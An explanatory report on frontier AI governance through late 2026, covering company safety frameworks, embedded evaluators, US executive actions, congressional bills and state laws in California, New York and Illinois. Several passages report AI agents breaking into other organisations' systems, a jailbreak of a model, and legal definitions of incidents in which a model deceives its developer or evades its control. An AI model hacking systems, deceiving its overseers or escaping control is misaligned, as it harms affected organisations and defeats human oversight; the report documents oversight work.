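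The published frameworks vary a lot and are mostly thin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

These scores are low, but the test is hard. AI companies have been writing such frameworks since 2023, whereas airlines have had decades of accidents to learn from, so comparing AI companies with each other is more informative. Most could improve a lot by adopting practices their competitors already use. A company that copied the best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

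The weakest parts are the ones an outsider would need to hold a company to its word. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" to keep discretion over major steps such as a pause. Seven of the twelve earned no points on internal audit. Several also judged their risk relative to competitors, so one company's lower standard could become an excuse for another's.

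Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the frameworks, so a careful company with a badly written document would score too low. The Future of Life Institute tried to grade conduct as well. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators and gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

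On the Seoul commitments, the index lists Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, though Anthropic's entry is based on its own survey answer. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still doing so. Z.ai and Mistral had signed but published no framework. Mistral has also signed the EU's code, so it may have had to give the AI Office a framework that the public can't see.

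The institute is not a neutral examiner. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. A different panel might well have given higher grades, but the missing documents would be harder to dispute because anyone can check for them.

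Better evidence may not come soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says outside assessment of whether developers follow their frameworks is limited, partly because companies publish little and no standard audit exists. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving in 2024.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

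Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its central promise was to pause training or deployment if the company's safeguards had not kept up with its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed that promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic replaced it with recommendations for the whole industry, including considering a pause, and expressly declined to commit to following them on its own.

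Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. This is a serious argument because a pause by one company does little about a danger that several companies are creating. But it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and by 2026 the company had more to lose by stopping.

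The index finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported having the option to slow down or pause. Their condition was that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify, and no agreement to do this exists.

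It is unclear whether any of this breaks the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and a company that drops its pledge to pause appears to have abandoned the substance of that promise. But a company can rewrite its own thresholds, and no one is responsible for deciding whether it has broken the commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the general problem that companies write the commitments, define the risks and judge their own compliance. The paper adds that when one company lowers its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

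### Outside evaluators move in

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that also provides for outside evaluators.

Ordinary outside testers see a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. An embedded evaluator can watch the model's training, read internal records and ask engineers what went wrong. This access addresses a weakness of all the studies above, their reliance on what companies choose to publish.

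Anthropic first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture for it, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

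On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. It had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year.

OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named four organisations:

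- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the methods their developers use to control them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, one on alignment and one on monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward).
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.
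- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it finds.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can get partly trained versions of models, source code and training data if their work requires them. That is far more than most outside testers have had. The restrictions are mainly on contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied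 that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

These limits matter more since OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, the dismissals may make other employees hesitate to tell evaluators about problems.

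Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, concludes that OpenAI chose credible organisations and plausibly met the White House accord, but has not met Altman's pledge. That seems right, since a real employee does not need permission to talk to colleagues. The best safeguard in the agreements is Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal. If OpenAI blocks an important line of inquiry, readers of Apollo's report should at least find out that something is missing.

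No embedded evaluator appears to have published findings by early December, and most of the pilots still had weeks or months to run. They have not yet dealt with the difficult case of an evaluator finding something that would justify delaying a valuable model. Before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes might "not amount to much" if their findings had little influence on real decisions.

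### Do promises lead to laws or delay them?

Governments often presented these commitments as a first step. The companies that signed the White House text said they intended to follow it until regulations on the same issues came into force. Bengio said at the time of the Seoul summit that its commitments would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor.

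The safety framework is the clearest case of a promise that became a legal duty. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and two years later both the EU's code and California's SB 53 relied on them. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. By 2025 a dozen companies had written one, so nobody could plausibly argue that doing so was impossible, and legislators had real examples to draw on when deciding what a framework should contain.

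A law that holds companies to their own frameworks also has the weaknesses of those frameworks. If a framework says that the company "may consider" a pause, a company that never considers one has probably not violated it. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of a fine could even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Anthropic already keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for Californian and EU law, and a company with two documents can put its strongest commitments in the one that no regulator enforces.

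Critics worry that voluntary commitments take the pressure off legislators, because a minister who can point to sixteen signatures has less need to spend time on a difficult bill. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action by a company that changes nothing. Commitments can also weaken before a law replaces them, and Axios read the 2026 index as a sign that this had begun. The United States still has no federal AI statute more than three years after the White House commitments, and Britain's government has not kept its promise to make the voluntary commitments binding.

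The timing fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Congress is divided and President Trump strongly opposes restrictions on AI, so the United States might have passed no law anyway. EU governments attended the same summits, and EU legislators agreed the main terms of the AI Act a month after Bletchley. Signing voluntary commitments did not slow them down, because they had already decided to legislate. The commitments seem to have given lawmakers ideas and precedents, but whether they passed a law depended on domestic politics.

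Lawmakers have gone further than companies had on incident reporting. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses with each other, and the forum later announced that they had, but not who had shared what. When the Future of Life Institute asked OpenAI about its policy for the institute's 2026 index, the company had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The EU and California had already made such reports compulsory.

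## How does the United States federal government oversee AI without a statute?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American, so the federal government could regulate most of the world's frontier developers directly, but Congress has never passed a law to do so. Presidents have relied instead on executive orders, voluntary testing agreements and powers that Congress created for other purposes. The government can adopt or abandon these tools quickly. In June 2026 it forced a frontier model off the market overnight, but it has published no rule on when it would do so again.

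### From reporting duties to voluntary tests

A few days before the 2023 Bletchley summit, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to report to the government on its training plans, its protection of the model's weights and the results of its adversarial tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to share this information even about unreleased models, but the order gave officials no power to stop a release.

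The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he told officials to review every policy and regulation that had come out of it, according to the text CustomsMobile reproduces.

The Commerce Department set up an AI safety institute under Biden. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a narrower job, concentrating on risks to national security. CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024, though MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

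Claude Mythos Preview made the testing look much more important. After Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026, news reports described White House and industry efforts to limit such models to a small number of organisations, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). On 5 May CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons as the main subjects.

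CAISI said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, but it's unclear from that number whether any of them affected a model's release. Like Britain's institute, CAISI gets access to a model only if the developer agrees.

### The order of June 2026

According to PBS, Trump cancelled a ceremony planned for 21 May to sign an order on frontier models because he disliked parts of the text and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft would have given the government 90 days to review a new model. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut this to 30 days, which LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, found to be the only significant change.

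The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber tasks. Developers can voluntarily ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners get early access so that they can repair their own systems before attackers have a similar tool.

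The NSA's benchmark measures an actual capability, unlike Biden's compute threshold. But developers can't prepare for a threshold they haven't seen, and the benchmark covers only cyber skills. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not count as a covered frontier model, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

Trump also ruled out stronger oversight, specifying that nothing in the relevant section of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not require safety testing or let the government stop a launch, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. The firm still saw a striking change for an administration that had once dismissed safety concerns as "hand-wringing".

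Officials finished the review framework by their deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. The Next Web reports that they had previewed it to a selected group of companies, which generally did not include smaller and open-source developers. A coalition of critics argued that this favours the largest laboratories, which can plan their releases around the review while other developers have to guess. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also objected to the secrecy. It is reasonable to hide the benchmark itself, because a published list of cyber tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers too. But that doesn't justify withholding basic information, such as what happens when the government and a developer disagree about a result.

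### The export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department took two of the most capable American models off the market. It told Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order reportedly came after Amazon shared a report with the administration. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), the report described a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 and raised fears about Chinese use.

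Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The department had not ordered the company to cut off Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) dates the shutdown to late that Friday. On 30 June, in a notice that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would start restoring access the next day. Anthropic didn't explain in the notice what had satisfied the department.

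The episode is the best evidence that a government can have real power over AI companies without an AI statute. The American order took effect within hours, whereas the European Commission has not yet used the AI Act to take a model off the market. That speed would matter a great deal if a model were about to help someone attack a power grid.

But export law was written to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners, so it was poorly suited to a safety problem. Legally, an American could have kept using a jailbroken Mythos 5, while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could not have helped to fix it. The models went offline worldwide only because checking nationality was difficult in practice. A company that could verify nationality might have kept selling the same model at home with the same flaw. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm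 Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider ways to check who their users are, which is sensible legal advice but would not make a model safer.

The source of the complaint is also awkward because Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that sells access to its models, makes competing models as well. Amazon's report may have been accurate, but a published procedure would at least have set out how officials should test a rival's claims and when the accused company could answer them. Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

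A developer that saw government action deprive Anthropic of its two best products for 18 days has a strong reason to cooperate when officials ask for early access, so the June order's description of participation as voluntary is misleading. The request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from Britain's institute until American tests were over had no known legal basis either, and Anthropic apparently complied. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does, though that probably overstates how systematic the current practice is.

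### The White House Accord

By September, several companies had admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and some of their chief executives were asking for a slower pace. Trump responded with another voluntary agreement, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The leaders of Microsoft, Amazon and others attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

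Each signatory promised four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with controls to stop them from hacking into systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee the process and receive the reports.

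Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes its text as saying that, over time, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The design resembles financial auditing, where a company checks itself, an outside firm checks the company, and the board is responsible for both checks. Financial auditors, however, follow common standards under a regulator. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company may choose its own.

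To follow this up, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks.

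The Force's leaders warned companies, in a message that Stan quotes, that they would not tolerate late incident reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The White House's account of the first meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws or rules. No federal law sets a deadline for reporting incidents, so it is hard to know what the consequence of a late report would be, though after June companies could easily imagine one.

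On 3 December officials met the signatories again and set the accord's first deadlines. Companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines are an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. Outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will find it much harder to judge the quality of the auditor's work.

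### The case against binding rules

The administration's main argument against binding rules is competition with China. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," Trump said in a September speech quoted in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (McQue, 2026). On this view, binding rules would slow American companies without slowing Chinese ones, and the country that came second would have to live with the winner's technology. In the June order, the administration adds that working closely with industry gets the best models quickly to the people who defend American networks.

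If the strongest Chinese systems are three to eight months behind, the 90-day review in the May draft could have used up the whole lead at the smaller estimate, and a 30-day review about a third of it. But a review before release delays sales and public use, while the laboratory can keep training its next model. The argument is therefore stronger against rules on training than against testing finished models, which is what most of the bills in Congress propose. Under the administration's own order in June, an American company lost 18 days of sales of its leading models, with no warning that would have let it prepare.

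Trump has also started talking to China about the same risks. He and President Xi Jinping agreed in September that safety measures were necessary, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Axios reported that after their summit the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. Beijing calls the latter an AI dialogue. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it places no duties on companies in either country, and neither government can use it to verify what the other's laboratories are building, so it does little yet to address Trump's worry that only one side would show restraint.

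Critics mostly attack the idea that companies can supervise themselves. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. If she is right, waiting is risky, because a rule that inspectors could enforce today may be much harder to enforce in two years. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed to Nvidia, whose chief executive signed the accord and has since faced hearings over his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy and the possible diversion of chips to China. Nvidia's case is a reasonable argument for stronger export enforcement, but it is weaker evidence about whether companies will test their models honestly, because it concerns chip sales.

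Most Americans side with the critics. In a September poll by AP and the research organisation NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The White House published a legislative framework in March, but none of the aims AP lists deals with the severe risks of frontier models. Those aims are to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI.

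### The bills before Congress

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Even before the elections, some Republicans wanted a law. In September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

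The proposals have become stricter in six months. In June, Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026). Trahan's revised version, the FRONTIER Act, would override only weaker state laws. It would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

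Two more bills followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and a full discussion draft two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act that same week. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. More radical proposals and a draft from Anthropic are also circulating.

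| Proposal | Who would test models | How the government could stop one | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary blocks release | Discussion draft; two Democrats, one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Regulator refuses the approval needed for release | Introduced by a Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Regulator blocks dangerous models | Revised by its Democratic sponsor |
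| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators registered with Commerce | Commerce asks a federal judge | Shared privately with members |
| Sanders and Casar bills | A federal review process, not yet created | Pause on large models; ban on superintelligence | In committee |
| National AI Charter Act | Government test facilities | Regulator withholds approval of high-risk systems | Framework, not yet a bill |

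Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills. It would have evaluators test a model before the developer used it internally, which would avoid the doubt about how far the EU's rules cover unreleased models. Under the bill, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. No other government has a power like that. CAISI would have to measure capability growth well enough to defend its limits in court, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

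Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, ban superintelligence permanently, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. In the EU, a model that crosses the same threshold is only subject to extra duties. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes regulating AI companies like national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, though her framework doesn't yet define an "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

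Anthropic's draft bill seems to be partly a response to the company's treatment in June. Large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Outside evaluators would have to warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours of an imminent severe risk. But the government could halt a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or its own escape from the developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and every other federal agency would lose the power to suspend one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

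A court hearing would protect companies from an order based on a rival's unchecked report. But the threshold is very high, and Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents the laboratories have disclosed caused harm on that scale. A judge would assess future risk rather than past damage, but officials with only a worrying test result might struggle to prove that a disaster was near. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic is asking for binding rules that, as it has written them, would limit the government's strongest existing power over its products.

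A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority delay a vote indefinitely. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Trump can still veto any of these bills, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 56 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them.

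Narrower measures are more likely to pass. Wiblin sees signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" that let a company shut its systems down. Congress can also attach provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, and members of both parties are already trying to add limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill. A comprehensive law would take longer to have any effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress enacted it in mid-2027, they would not bind developers until around the end of 2028.

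## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois add?

Congress is still debating bills that may not bind anyone before the end of 2028, but frontier developers already have legal duties in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though the most distinctive rule in the Illinois law, an annual independent audit, does not apply until 2028.

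The United States therefore relies on more than voluntary agreements and powers meant for other purposes. But the three state laws mostly require disclosure. The European Commission can test a model itself or stop its release, while none of the state laws gives officials those powers.

### What the three laws require

The three states use almost identical definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

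The terms below come from the texts of the acts, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). S. 8828 amended the RAISE Act before that act took effect.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones |
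| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for "large" | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Published safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent |
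| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who can sue for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

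The main penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a powerful model and little revenue would have to report a serious incident, but none of the acts sets a civil penalty if it doesn't.

The frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which the acts define as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A large developer must explain how it sets risk thresholds, uses outside evaluators and protects model weights, among other things. It must also follow its framework. It can weaken the framework later, but it must publish and justify the change within 30 days.

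California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. The difference could matter, because vagueness is the main fault of the frameworks that companies have published so far. The New York office can also write its own regulations and consider further reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power, so the legislature would probably have to act if the frameworks were not detailed enough.

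All three laws cover models that a company has not yet released. A large developer must describe how it manages the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that the model evades human oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. Lawyers still dispute how far EU law covers internal testing, so the American states are arguably ahead here. But the company writes the summary itself, and the acts give officials no right to examine the model. In California, the company can choose a different "reasonable" schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to any change.

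### What counts as an incident

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly, so their reporting rules are less strict than the deadlines suggest. New York and Illinois give developers only 72 hours, and the clock can start as soon as a developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. But the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get round the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

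If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's best model, the developer would have no duty under these laws to report the theft until somebody was hurt. The EU's code gives its signatories five days to report such a theft. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment without injuring anyone might not count as a reportable incident either, unless it had also deceived its developer. Legislators probably wanted to spare officials many trivial reports, but the definition excludes many of the warnings that would be most useful before a disaster.

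The whistleblower rules partly make up for this, because an employee can report a danger before it has hurt anyone. In California and Illinois, a developer may not punish staff who work on these risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In California, though not under Illinois's act, once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

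Neither state lists outside evaluators among the recipients of protected disclosures. The new protections might therefore not have helped the two former OpenAI employees who believed the company had dismissed them over their communications with evaluators, even if they were right. This omission will matter more as companies give more evaluators access.

### SB 53's first year

There is little public evidence of what SB 53 has achieved so far. The leading developers already had safety frameworks, as the legislature acknowledged in the act, so the law didn't create them. The legislature complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. Since January, a large developer that ignores its framework has risked a lawsuit as well as bad publicity.

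The number of incident reports is not public. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start producing its anonymised annual summaries until 1 January 2027. The attorney general has to summarise whistleblower reports from the same date. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow or that companies failed to report.

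In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute was over how to interpret a sentence that OpenAI itself had written, which makes the law awkward to enforce. By early December, the attorney general appeared to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53.

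### Auditors in Illinois and California

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). CSIS reports that California legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, while New York dropped its version after fierce opposition.

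From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but it may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on site. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

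The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a company could hire an auditor with which it also ran a joint business. Anthropic had a joint business with Accenture when it chose the firm as an embedded evaluator.

The audit is also narrow. The auditor has to determine whether the company complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, and assess the internal controls behind that compliance, but does not have to test the model or judge whether the company's risk thresholds are sensible. A developer with a lax framework could pass easily, though the auditor should at least catch a developer that publishes a strict framework and ignores it.

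On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813, which requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would audit AI developers. The agency will consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, sound methods of assessing risk and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending organizations that fall short. Developers do not have to use one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

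Developers that expect lawsuits may still have a reason to volunteer for an audit under the new standards. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 became law on the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It covers auditors that check compliance with state law, and CIO Dive reports that it creates a state registry with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an earlier version that would also have let the public report auditors' misconduct, and that officials expected to cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

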